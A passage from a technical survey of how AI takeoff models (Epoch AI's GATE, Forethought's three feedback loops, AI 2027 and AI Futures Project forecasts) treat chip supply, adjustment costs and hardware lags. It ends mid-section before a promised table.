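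The value of λ is small for two reasons. A study of the chess program Stockfish suggested an exponent of about 0.4 for human research effort, so a tenfold increase in effort makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. Epoch AI then multiplied this exponent by 0.35 because some of any extra spending raises the price of research labour instead of buying more of it. With the resulting λ of 0.14, a tenfold increase in spending speeds up progress by only 38%.

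### Where the default values come from

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment timescale, a | 2 years (range 1–4) | Fab construction times |
| Cost exponent, χ | 4 (range 3–5) | Judgement that chip supply is harder to expand than other capital |
| Depreciation, δ | 30% a year | Failures of graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer |
| Starting FLOP per dollar | 10^18 a year | Speed and price of NVIDIA's H100 chip |
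| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10^23 a year | Energy limits of current chip technology |
| Starting hardware research | $100 billion a year | Intel's research budget, extrapolated to about 100 firms |
| Starting growth of FLOP per dollar | 27.5% a year | Doubling time of about 2.5 years |

The adjustment timescale comes from VerWey's data on 635 fab construction projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. TSMC gives a longer time for a leading-edge fab, three to five years including the ramp. A more basic problem is that Epoch AI uses this construction time in a cost formula. A two-year timescale makes fast expansion expensive in GATE, but the planner still gets chips in the year it pays for them, whereas a real fab that takes two years to build produces nothing in the first year.

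Epoch AI interprets the reciprocal of the timescale as the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. With a two-year timescale, that rate would be 50% a year, but the formula already gives a cost of almost four times the base price at that rate.

There is less evidence for the exponent. Economists have estimated adjustment costs for ordinary capital, with timescales of about one to three years in British data and 0.1 to 10 years across a wider set of estimates. Epoch AI had no comparable estimate for computing hardware, so it started from the exponent of 2 that economists usually choose for ordinary capital and assumed a much higher value, 4, for chips. That value is a guess, though a higher exponent is reasonable because few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them.

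The base price is also uncertain. It comes from what buyers paid for H100 chips during a very rapid expansion, so it probably already includes some premium for speed, and the formula then adds a second premium.

### Adjustment costs and time to build

Economists also represent slow investment with "time to build", in which a project takes a set number of periods to complete however much the investor spends. Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, used it in a model of business cycles that they fitted to quarterly data for the post-war American economy. They considered it crucial to the model that new productive capital took more than one period to construct, and they found the fit surprisingly good for such a simple model.

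Later evidence was less favourable. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses a very similar model, but its estimates conflict with the earlier results. The model left much of the variation in investment in buildings and equipment unexplained. Neither paper is about chips, though, and the recorded construction times of fabs are a better reason to include a delay in a model of chip supply.

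To compare the two rules, suppose a buyer wants to double a stock of chips that would cost $100 billion at base price, and that chips neither wear out nor improve in the meantime. Under the adjustment cost, the buyer pays according to GATE's formula, applied in yearly steps, and doubling over three years means growing the stock by 26% a year. Under time to build, every order takes two years, which is also the value Epoch AI uses for its timescale.

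| Rule | Cost of doubling in one year | Cost of doubling in three years |
|---|---|---|
| No friction | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| GATE's adjustment cost | $1,000 billion | $209 billion |
| Two-year time to build | Impossible | $100 billion, if ordered by the end of year one |

The one-year figure depends somewhat on the yearly steps. If the stock grew continuously over the year, each addition would make the next one slightly cheaper, and doubling would cost about $570 billion. Depreciation raises the cost because the buyer would also have to replace chips that wore out. At GATE's default depreciation rate, with yearly steps, doubling would cost about $2.1 trillion in one year or $920 billion over three.

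The weakness of the adjustment cost is that a planner with enough money can still expand unrealistically fast. GATE starts with about 10^28 operations a year for running AI, which would cost only $10 billion at the default base price. Under the formula, spending $200 billion in the first year would add about 1.3 times the starting stock, and spending $20 trillion would add about 5.1 times. A hundred times the money therefore buys only about four times the expansion, but the planner can still multiply the world's AI compute almost sixfold in a year. In practice, most of the necessary fabs would still be unfinished by then.

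Time to build has the opposite weakness, since buyers cannot shorten the wait by paying more. Real suppliers can shorten it when demand is high, as ASML and xAI have done. A fixed wait also does not limit the size of an order. In the example, a buyer could increase the stock tenfold in two years at the base price. A model with time to build therefore needs a separate limit on volume, such as the growth rate for chip spending in the Full Takeoff Model.

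Chip supply involves both a minimum wait and a cost that rises with speed. Buyers can pay to speed up a data centre or to persuade a toolmaker to hire more staff, but a wafer still has to spend weeks in the fab before anyone can package the chips. A model could combine a minimum wait with a cost that rises for faster or larger projects. GATE includes only the cost, so it probably makes expansion too easy over a few months, when extra money can do little to speed up production. Over several years, it could make expansion either too easy or too hard, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured.

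### Investing before the need arises

In the standard version of GATE, the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will require, how research will improve chips and what chips will cost. Because the last chips bought in a rapid expansion are so expensive, the planner has good reason to start early and spread its purchases over many years.

Early purchases also make later ones cheaper, because the cost of an addition depends on its size relative to the existing stock. Adding $100 billion worth of chips in a single yearly step costs $1,000 billion if the existing stock is worth $100 billion, but $375 billion if it is worth $200 billion.

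There are also reasons to wait. At 30% depreciation a year, only about half of a purchase is left after two years, and newer chips are better. A real chipmaker can avoid part of this loss by building a fab early and making the latest design when customers need it. GATE's planner can't, because the model combines chips, fabs and data centres into one stock of computing power and so can't represent a fab that sits idle until orders arrive.

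In Epoch AI's simulations, starting early is far better than waiting. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE: Modeling the Trajectory of AI and Automation* (2025), reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level when it was published. Most of this investment comes before AI has produced much of value. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI development, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic and advises readers to use the model for general patterns, not exact numbers.

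This kind of foresight can hide the effect of a hardware delay. Suppose chips took two years to arrive and the planner knew it would need $100 billion worth of them in 2030. It would order them in 2028, and at an interest rate of 5% the delay would cost it about $10 billion. The chips would arrive on time, and AI would pass from one level of automation to the next about as quickly as with no delay. The delay would have a large effect only at the start of the simulation, when the planner could not have ordered earlier, or after a surprise.

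GATE's planner, which invests trillions of dollars before the first returns, is a poor guide to how much spare capacity would exist when AI began to accelerate. Real companies also plan ahead, but they compete with each other, disagree about how much AI will be worth, and have to persuade lenders and shareholders to pay for factories that may not be needed.

An optional part of GATE makes the planner less certain about the largest share of tasks that AI can ever automate. The user specifies several possible values and the probability of each. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors start with a 50% probability that automation will stop at half of all tasks, 30% that it will stop at 80%, and 20% that it will reach every task. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they discard the first possibility and divide its probability equally between the other two, which raises them to 55%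 and 45%. The updating rule in *GATE* would instead give 60% and 40%, because it keeps the remaining probabilities in their original proportions.

Under uncertainty, the planner invests less at first because automation might stop at a level that leaves much of the hardware underused. If automation passes that level, the planner suddenly wants many more chips but is starting from a smaller stock. The adjustment cost then matters more than it does under perfect foresight, and so would a true delay if GATE had one.

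Even with this option, the planner knows when AI will be able to do the next task unless its path stops first, because all the possible paths are identical until one of them stops. The planner is also certain about the future of chip technology. Another option makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, but it then follows its original plan even when research goes better than it expected.

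### The research-jump test

GATE can't represent the research-jump test exactly, because the model's research input is money. The closest equivalent is to multiply research spending by ten in the equation for FLOP per dollar and leave spending on chips unchanged.

Better chips would go on sale immediately, but they would be only slightly better. Growth in FLOP per dollar would rise from 27.5% to about 38% a year. After a year, the chips on sale would be about 45% better than at the time of the jump, compared with about 31% without it. In the Full Takeoff Model, the research frontier improves about eightfold over the same year, or threefold after allowing for duplicated effort.

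Nearly all of this difference comes from the value of λ, which may be too low for AI researchers. Human researchers become more expensive when companies compete to hire them, but developers can copy an AI researcher for the price of the compute. Without the reduction for rising prices, λ would be 0.4, and chips would nearly double in quality in the first year. At the top of Epoch AI's range, where λ is 1, they would become about nine times as good, ignoring physical limits. GATE's small response to the jump therefore results mostly from an assumption about research and has little to do with manufacturing.

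Installed compute would begin to rise at once, but slowly, because only new purchases would be more efficient and the adjustment cost would absorb part of that gain. The cost depends on how much computing power the planner adds, not on how many chips it buys, so doubling FLOP per dollar has the same effect on the stock as doubling the budget. For example, a planner might add 30% a year, just enough to replace the chips that wear out. If FLOP per dollar doubled and the budget stayed the same, it would add about 43% a year instead of 60%.

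This is hard to justify for a new design that existing production lines can print, such as NVIDIA's Rubin chip. The fab processes the same number of wafers and needs no new machines, so there is no obvious reason for the expansion to cost more. For a gain that requires a new manufacturing process, GATE has the opposite problem, because the better chips go on sale immediately when they should take years. Davidson's model also applies a single delay to both kinds of improvement.

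The planner has nothing to decide when budgets are fixed. If it could change its spending and knew the jump was coming, it would have a reason to postpone some purchases until the better chips were available, but not too many, since catching up quickly would be expensive.

### The reviews by Golub and Greenblatt

Epoch AI published two detailed reviews of the model, but commissioned no experiment to test these assumptions. In one review, the economist Ben Golub praised the distinction between hardware improvements, which apply only to new equipment, and software improvements, which apply to old and new equipment alike. He thought nobody had modelled this before. That may be true of academic economics, but Davidson's 2023 model already made the same distinction.

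Golub called some of the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and wanted a better explanation of the formulas, especially the one for capital. He still thought writing them down was useful because it gave other researchers something definite to argue about. He also suggested adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which he expected could change the timing of AI progress considerably. For chip supply, modelers could use these to study buyers who invest less than the planner, or firms that overinvest in the hope of winning a monopoly.

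Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more critical. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that GATE was better than earlier models at showing how AI revenue could pay for more fabs. But he could not see how it handled the possibility that AI would substantially change the speed of fab construction. AI might automate the construction work, or very advanced systems might bypass the existing semiconductor supply chain, perhaps with nanotechnology. He considered GATE's assumptions on such questions fatal because they amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, so he was unsure whether different settings could meet his objections.

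In GATE, more capable AI does not directly speed up fab construction, because the timescale and exponent of the adjustment cost are constants. More spending helps much less than a shorter timescale would. When the stock is already growing very fast, spending ten times as much makes it grow less than twice as fast. Shortening the adjustment timescale from two years to one would reduce the cost of doubling the stock in a year from ten times the base price to less than four times.

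Greenblatt's objection is strongest late in a takeoff, when AI can do most of the work of designing, building and running a fab. It matters less early on, when people still do most of that work and a constant cost is a reasonable approximation. GATE is also meant mainly for the period before full automation, and Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions are likely to be poor near full automation and afterwards.

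When Epoch AI announced the model, it thanked both reviewers but did not respond to Greenblatt's point about fabs. The limitations discussed in *GATE* mostly concern the opposite possibility, that chip manufacturing capacity or electricity could slow the growth of compute in ways the adjustment cost doesn't capture. A user who expects AI to speed up construction can choose a shorter timescale, but the model then applies it from the start of 2025, long before AI could help build fabs.

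## A separate lag for each feedback loop, and lags that AI may shorten

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE each apply a single rule to every improvement in chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill instead give a separate lag to each of the main ways AI could improve AI. They did not build a simulation, but use rough durations for the lags to argue about which kind of progress would come first and how suddenly. They also consider that AI might become good enough at engineering to shorten the lags, a possibility that a constant delay rules out.

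### The three loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in each of which AI improves a different input to its own development.

| Loop | What AI does | Lag | Main cause of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and fine-tuning | About 3 months | Training a new leading model |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months | Changing factories and printing a stock of new chips |
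| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, with robots | Years | Building new fabs |

The chip technology loop improves chip quality, and the chip production loop increases the number of chips. Davidson's earlier model has no real equivalent of the production loop, because in that model AI speeds up fab construction only by making the whole economy grow faster.

The figure of "many months" for chip technology comes mostly from the time needed to replace the existing stock. Forethought thinks manufacturers can start printing a new design within weeks. Printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year, assuming the number of AI chips grows in line with NVIDIA's revenue from them, which had been doubling about every 12 months. A developer that wanted new chips only for its largest training run could get them sooner by giving that run a larger share of the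 supply.

"Within weeks" refers to when printing starts. NVIDIA's Rubin chip took about fourteen months to get from the fab to large sales. But if each new chip is several times as powerful as an existing one, fewer are needed to match the computing power of the existing stock. A lag of about a year therefore seems reasonable for designs that suit existing production lines.

A lag of months is too short for improvements in lithography. A reader of the Forethought paper objected that improvements at ASML must take longer because they often require new fabs, and the objection was accepted in the reply.

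### What an average delay conceals

In an appendix, Forethought divides the loops further. Within software, a developer can fine-tune a model in days, while data from physical experiments takes much longer to collect. Within chip technology, existing production lines can often print a new design almost at once, improvements to lithography machines take longer, and basic research on materials can take longer still. Within chip production, assembling the final parts of a fab takes less time than building the machines that make its equipment.

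A single average delay is accurate only if the mix of quick and slow improvements stays the same, which is unlikely during a takeoff. Forethought expects anyone trying to speed up AI to start with the improvements that have the shortest lags and move on to slower ones as the quick gains run out. In hardware, they would start with designs for existing production lines and change the factories later. If nothing shortened the individual lags, the average would rise as the takeoff went on, so a constant delay of one year would be too long at the start and too short later.

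Forethought thinks a feedback loop can move faster than its slowest part, both because the slow parts often contribute little and because AI progress from the fast parts will shorten the slow parts' lags. The first reason is strong for software, where new models and fine-tuning matter more than physical data collection. It is weaker for chips, because Forethought counts ASML's research, which is slow to take effect, among the main sources of progress, along with chip design. The argument for chips therefore depends more on the second reason.

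### Why software would probably come first

Forethought argues that AI will automate the three loops in order of their lags, shortest first. The argument is mostly about how easy the work in each loop is to automate.

Software research happens entirely on computers. AI companies can generate the data needed to automate it, and they have direct access to their own employees' work. The short lag gives them a further incentive to automate it, because the benefits come sooner.

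Chip research is also mostly thinking, by Forethought's definition, but it is harder to automate. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices at companies that do not develop AI, so there is less data to train AI on. The tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production is the last to be automated because it involves physical work across the whole supply chain, from mining to running factories, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

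These premises are plausible, but the second loop may not start later than the first. Companies are already applying AI agents to chip design. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) reports that the design-software company Synopsys announced a speed-up of up to 50 times on one selected task, producing a validated description of a circuit's logic. Wang cautions that such figures come from vendors and do not measure the time to deliver a chip. Still, they suggest that AI could automate much of chip design at about the same time as software research, with process development at TSMC and machine development at ASML following later.

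Even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, software would improve faster at first. A better training method could produce a new model, and that model could start work on the next method, before the first new chip had left the fab. Forethought's conclusion about the order therefore holds even if its premises about chip design are wrong. It would be weakened more if software gains soon ran out.

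### Gradual, bumpy and rapid takeoffs

Forethought describes three scenarios, which differ mainly in what software can achieve before better hardware arrives.

In the gradual scenario, software alone does not produce an explosion. Progress stays fairly slow until AI is improving chips and building factories, and then it accelerates. In the bumpy scenario, software improves very quickly for a while but reaches its limits early. Progress slows until the hardware loops take effect, and then speeds up again.

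In the rapid scenario, software improves effective compute by at least six orders of magnitude within months. A thousandfold increase equals about one step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by Forethought's rule of thumb, so this would be at least two such steps. The resulting AI shortens the lags in chip technology and chip production so much that the hardware loops take over from the software loop before anyone notices software slowing down.

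The rapid scenario depends on this shortening. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview by a careers-advice organisation, gives 3 to 12 months for a software-led explosion. If it lasted nine months and AI also took over chip research at the start, the first improved designs would, at Rubin's pace, reach large sales about five months after software had levelled off. If further progress needed a new fab, which takes three to five years including the ramp, the gap would be more than two years and the scenario would be bumpy.

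The gap could be avoided even if lags don't shorten. The software explosion might last well over a year, which would be long enough for new designs but not for new fabs. Chipmakers might also be close to completing large new fabs that were ordered for other reasons. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching effective physical limits, so a longer explosion is possible, but a faster one would reach those limits sooner.

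The gradual and bumpy scenarios would leave people more time to prepare. Forethought thinks researchers have neglected both, since most discussion assumes that AI far beyond human ability would arrive before any large industrial expansion.

### Which lags could AI shorten?

Whether very capable AI could shorten a hardware lag depends on what causes the lag. The following classification is a rough judgement based on the work each stage involves.

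| Stage | What better thinking could shorten | What needs robots, machines or construction | What takes time physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | Most of the work | Little | Tests on the first samples |
| Wafer fabrication | Waits between steps | Faster transport, extra equipment | The process steps themselves |
| Production ramp | Finding the causes of defects | More packaging and testing lines | Repeated passes through the fab |
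| Lithography machines | Design and planning of tests | Assembly, factories for parts | Making and calibrating precise components |
| New fab or data centre | Planning and permit applications | Nearly all the building work | Some tests before opening |

Design is the easiest stage to speed up, but writing the circuit description is only part of it. Wang gives a formula for the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

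1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

With f = 0.2 and s = 20, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 1.25. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the share for real projects. An AI that could also check designs would speed up more of the job. It might also save time later, because a design that fails may have to go through the fab again. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked on the first attempt at manufacture.

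Inside the fab, the distinction between thinking and physical processing is quite clear. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides the time a product spends there into processing, waiting and transport. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, and perhaps the transport, but it can't make a layer of material form faster. Using 2021 figures, Wang gives about 12 weeks for wafer fabrication and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wang also reports that AI has raised equipment throughput by about 3 to 5% in selected uses. Far more capable AI could presumably do better, for example by redesigning the process to need fewer steps, but developing a new process has its own long lag.

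If wafer fabrication took about four months of Rubin's fourteen-month lag, and AI cut the other ten months to one, a new chip would reach large sales in five months. Even if AI eliminated those ten months, the four months of fabrication would remain. So AI could plausibly cut the lag for new designs by nearly two-thirds without changing the physical process, which would close the gap in the nine-month example. This estimate is optimistic, because some of the ten months were spent on expanding output and on customers' tests, which better thinking can shorten only to a limited extent.

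New fabs are harder to speed up. Planning, permits and diagnosing faulty chips all involve a lot of thinking, but people or robots still have to put up the building and install the tools. The recent speed-ups at ASML and xAI show that existing methods can save some time. Saving much more would probably take a large robot workforce. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, might produce between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year. But somebody would have to design the robots, convert the factories and train the robots for precise work before any fab benefited.

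This is a general difficulty for the rapid scenario, because a machine that shortens the hardware lag is itself hardware, and the first ones have to come out of existing factories at about the existing pace. Software can shorten a lag immediately only where the delay comes from planning, scheduling, design or how companies allocate scarce equipment. These causes account for a good part of the wait for a new chip design but much less of the wait for a new fab. The rapid scenario is therefore fairly credible for chip technology on existing production lines. For chip production, a pause of a year or more after a short software explosion seems more likely than no pause.

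Forethought is more optimistic about the very long run. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that physical systems can copy something like a computer that fast. Forethought concludes that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace, but presents this as a theoretical possibility, not a forecast. It also concedes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that machines that make flexible computers might take longer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, accepts that AI might shorten each loop substantially but thinks each probably has a minimum duration, which would prevent growth from accelerating without limit.

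### The research-jump test

In Forethought's account, if chip research increased tenfold, buyers would start to get improved designs for existing production lines within about a year. Gains that needed new lithography machines would come years later. The production loop would not respond at all, because the scenario holds spending on fabs constant.

While a lag is shrinking, new chips reach the market faster than researchers invent them, which can't happen with a fixed delay. In the Full Takeoff Model's version of the test, the first year of extra research makes the best chip designs about eight times as good. With a fixed one-year delay, those chips go on sale after 24 months. If the delay instead falls steadily from twelve months to six during the first year, they go on sale after 18 months. The first day's results still take a year to reach the market, so the whole year's progress arrives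 between months 12 and 18.

### How strong a loop is, and how soon it acts

A loop's strength determines whether each round of progress comes faster than the last, while its lag determines how long the effects take to appear. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of being strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It puts the chance at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

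The production loop is the most likely to accelerate because doubling the number of robots and factories roughly doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in the robots raises the return further. So the loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start.

The next table shows how a loop's strength and lag interact. Each loop runs alone, and annual research input rises in proportion to the technology in use. The first year's research equals all previous research in the field, as in the earliest version of the research-jump test. The returns parameter r is how many times output doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The chip loop has r = 2, well below the historical figure of about five, because AI would mostly add thinking rather than laboratories. The example ignores the time it takes to replace old chips.

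| Loop | r | Lag | Gain in use after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2 | 3 months | 2.2-fold | 6.8-fold | 26-fold |
| Chip technology | 2 | 15 months | None | 3.1-fold | 9.3-fold |
| Chip technology with a shorter lag | 2 | 3 months | 4.2-fold | 250-fold | Past physical limits |

With its ordinary lag, the stronger chip loop stays behind software until the sixth year, but it would be ahead within the first year if the lag were three months. The exact timing depends on the starting assumptions, but the comparison shows why the rapid scenario needs a shorter lag as well as a strong chip loop.

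Economic models of these loops have mostly studied how strong the loops are. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research fields in which progress and automation in one field make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

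A simplified version with two fields shows how software and hardware combine. The supply of AI research labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip quality, so doublings of either one add up. Let f be the share of a field's research that AI does. If AI labour doubles, the field's total research input rises by about f doublings, and its technology eventually improves by f × r doublings. Progress accelerates if the two fields together return more than the one doubling that went in:

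f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) > 1

Suppose AI does all software research, with r at 0.9, which is slightly too low for progress to accelerate through software alone. If AI also does 5% of chip research, with r at 5, the total is 0.9 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.15, and progress accelerates. A little automation of chip research can make a large difference because past returns to that research have been so high. Davidson and colleagues report a similar pattern in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, a point where the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances quickly enough.

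Neither the inequality nor the research equation, as Ord presents it, includes a lag. The rate of progress at each moment depends on the technology of that moment, as if researchers could use every discovery immediately. This is a fair approximation for software over six years. For chips, it makes the gains arrive a year or more too early, and several years too early where they require new factories. If the lag did not shorten, the acceleration could therefore come well after the date in the simulation, even if the feedback loops were just as strong. The six-year figure is best read as the time the process would take if hardware discoveries took effect immediately.

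Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast leaves out the hardware loops because he considers compute unlikely to join the feedback over such short periods. In his model, software alone sustains an acceleration only if AI learns to do more research tasks and also becomes cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. Both happen fast enough in 49% of his simulations. Forethought's estimate for software is almost the same, but the agreement adds less support than it seems to, because both rely on the same uncertain literature about how quickly algorithms become more efficient. If software alone falls just short, the outcome depends on hardware and how long it takes to arrive.

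## Takeoff models in which AI does not affect the compute supply

Several widely cited takeoff forecasts leave out the hardware loops. Some hold computing power constant throughout the takeoff. Others let it grow, but along a path that the modeller sets beforehand and that AI progress inside the model can't change. Economists call such an input exogenous. In the research-jump test, installed compute in all of these models stays the same as it would have been without the jump, however long one waits.

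### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very fast AI progress. One of its research supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long AI would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. A superhuman coder does the coding work of AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and in far greater numbers. Superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

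The forecasters first estimate how long each step would take if only humans did the research, with a fixed stock of chips. Their medians are about four years to get from the superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researchers, 19 more to one far better than any of them, and 95 more to superintelligence. Then they allow for AI speeding up the research, by a factor of 5 at the start, 25 and 250 at the two intermediate milestones, and 2,000 at the end. In the middle step, for example, a speed-up that climbs from 25 to 250 shortens 19 years to less than four months. The takeoff has a median length of about a year, from March 2027, when the first superhuman coder appears in the scenario, to April 2028.

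Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast assumes no increase in training compute. They focus on software because a better hardware design takes substantial time to produce at scale.

That explains why Kokotajlo and Lifland leave out chips designed by AI, but holding compute constant also leaves out chips that would be made without AI's help. AI 2027's companion document, *Compute Forecast*, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through December 2027, because the world's supply is growing and the company is taking a larger share of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland list the growth of training and experiment compute among the things they had no time to model.

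### The AI Futures Project's later models

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to develop, replaced the constant compute supply with a growing one. The leading developer's compute follows a projected series, and its growth can slow because of limits on chip production, investment or energy. In the model, AI speeds up software research, first by automating coding and then by improving "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It doesn't speed up chip design or production.

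The growing supply makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because a software explosion that dies out can still lead to superintelligence some years later, once enough ordinary chips have arrived. The model measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff, which is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. With Lifland's parameters, it gives a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three.

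Lifland, one of the model's developers, forecasts a faster takeoff than the model does, at 30% and 60%. Much of the 17-point difference at three years is a manual correction for hardware, because the model simplifies by treating the compute path as exogenous. Lifland thinks that automated chip research, chip production and other economic activity have longer lead times than software, but that "a year might be enough" for them to make a substantial difference.

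The project's mid-2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added a delay for training a new model before better algorithms can take effect, which made takeoff somewhat slower. It still omitted the hardware loops and used compute projections from the previous December, although one of the three forecasters had since come to expect more capital spending on AI.

That forecaster accounts for hardware by capping the length of each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. The cap often shortens long takeoffs but never affects one that software would complete within two years.

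### Where the 18 months comes from

Papers from late 2026 cite the AI Futures Project for an 18-month takeoff. The figure comes from the project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. It is the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This end point is less capable than superintelligence, so the 18-month figure describes a slower takeoff than AI 2027's one-year median.

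The figure of 1.5 years for a takeoff at full speed is what imaginary risk assessors conclude in a worked example, not a model result. The AI Futures Project offers it "for the sake of example", just after saying it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the 18-month takeoff as a target for fitting an illustrative scenario, and repeats the main results with a 36-month takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) at one point calls the 18 months an estimate, which is too strong.

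In both papers, compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so it grows eightfold during the takeoff. Research speed rises with the square root of compute. If compute stayed at its starting level, Gan's equation would give a takeoff of about 32 months instead of about 18, so compute growth can shorten a takeoff considerably even when AI does not cause it.

### Davidson and Houlden's software-only model

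Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start their model when AI can fully automate AI research. They define this as AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant from then on to study software by itself, and they call this assumption conservative because the supply would probably still be growing.

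They estimate how many years of progress, at the recent pace, software would compress into one year, rather than the time between two levels of capability. They put the chance of at least three years' worth at about 60% and the chance of at least ten at about 20%. Three years' worth is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Since they credit software with only half of recent progress, software alone would have to advance six years at its own recent pace to produce this increase.

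A footnote roughly converts the model's results for comparison with AI 2027. If superintelligence is about ten years of progress beyond the starting point, the model gives a probability of around 20% that takeoff is faster than the AI 2027 median.

### When leaving out AI-designed chips is harmless

Setting the path of compute in advance has the same effect as assuming a hardware delay longer than the takeoff. In models with a fixed delay, such as the Full Takeoff Model, a takeoff shorter than the delay ends before AI's discoveries can improve any of the chips that companies buy. With a preset path, AI's discoveries don't improve those chips however long the takeoff lasts.

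Assuming that AI does not affect the compute supply is harmless if takeoff is shorter than the minimum time needed to turn an AI-made chip design into installed compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for this assumption. It focuses on software partly because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

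"Years" is right for a new fab or manufacturing process, but the quickest route takes less time. Rubin took about fourteen months to go from the fab to large sales. That excludes design and some installation, though AI might shorten both. The table uses fourteen months as a rough minimum, on the assumption that AI-designed chips enter the fab on the first day of takeoff.

| Forecast | Compute path | Start and end | Length | Time left after 14 months |
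|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median | Constant | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | Constant | Full automation of AI research to 3 years' progress beyond it | 1 year or less (60% likely) | None |
| Gan, main scenario | Doubles every 6 months | Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI | 18 months | 4 months |
| Gan, slower variant | Doubles every 6 months | The same | 36 months | 22 months |
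| AI Futures Project, Lifland's parameters | Projected growth | Automated Coder to superintelligence | Over 3 years (57% likely) | More than 22 months |

If every new chip from month 14 of the 18-month scenario were twice as good as Gan's compute path implies, takeoff would end only about nine days earlier by Gan's equation. This is because the better chips would still be a modest part of the stock of chips, and research speed rises more slowly than compute. If the same equation is fitted to a 36-month takeoff, those chips would save about three months, and later designs could save more.

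The assumption that compute stays constant is reasonable for takeoffs of up to about a year and a half, but it gets worse for longer ones. It fails badly at the slow end of the AI 2027 forecast, where the 80% range for superintelligence extends past 2100, because compute is very unlikely to stay constant for seventy years. That part of the range is best read as the chance that software alone would not be enough to reach superintelligence.

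Two qualifications make the test stricter. First, AI might speed up chip research well before the chosen starting point, so the first improved chips could arrive early in the takeoff. Engineers already use AI agents in chip design, and a compute path extrapolated from past growth may include only part of the gain. Second, a preset path leaves out the possibility that AI attracts more investment in chips, or that a developer rents chips other companies already run. Renting requires no manufacturing, so it could happen even during a very short takeoff.

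### Why software research may have to wait for chips

The lengths in the table also depend on how far software can improve without more compute. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, and AI 2027's compute forecast assigns 35% of the leading company's compute to such experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Software progress would then depend on the arrival of new chips, so delays in producing them would slow takeoff even when AI does not affect the compute supply in the model.

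*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers possible shortages of compute for running AI researchers and training the next model, as well as for experiments.

How much the shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, σ, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The next table shows the difference using a standard formula that gives them equal weight at the start. Compute is constant in the second and third columns, and the last column shows what doubling it would then add.

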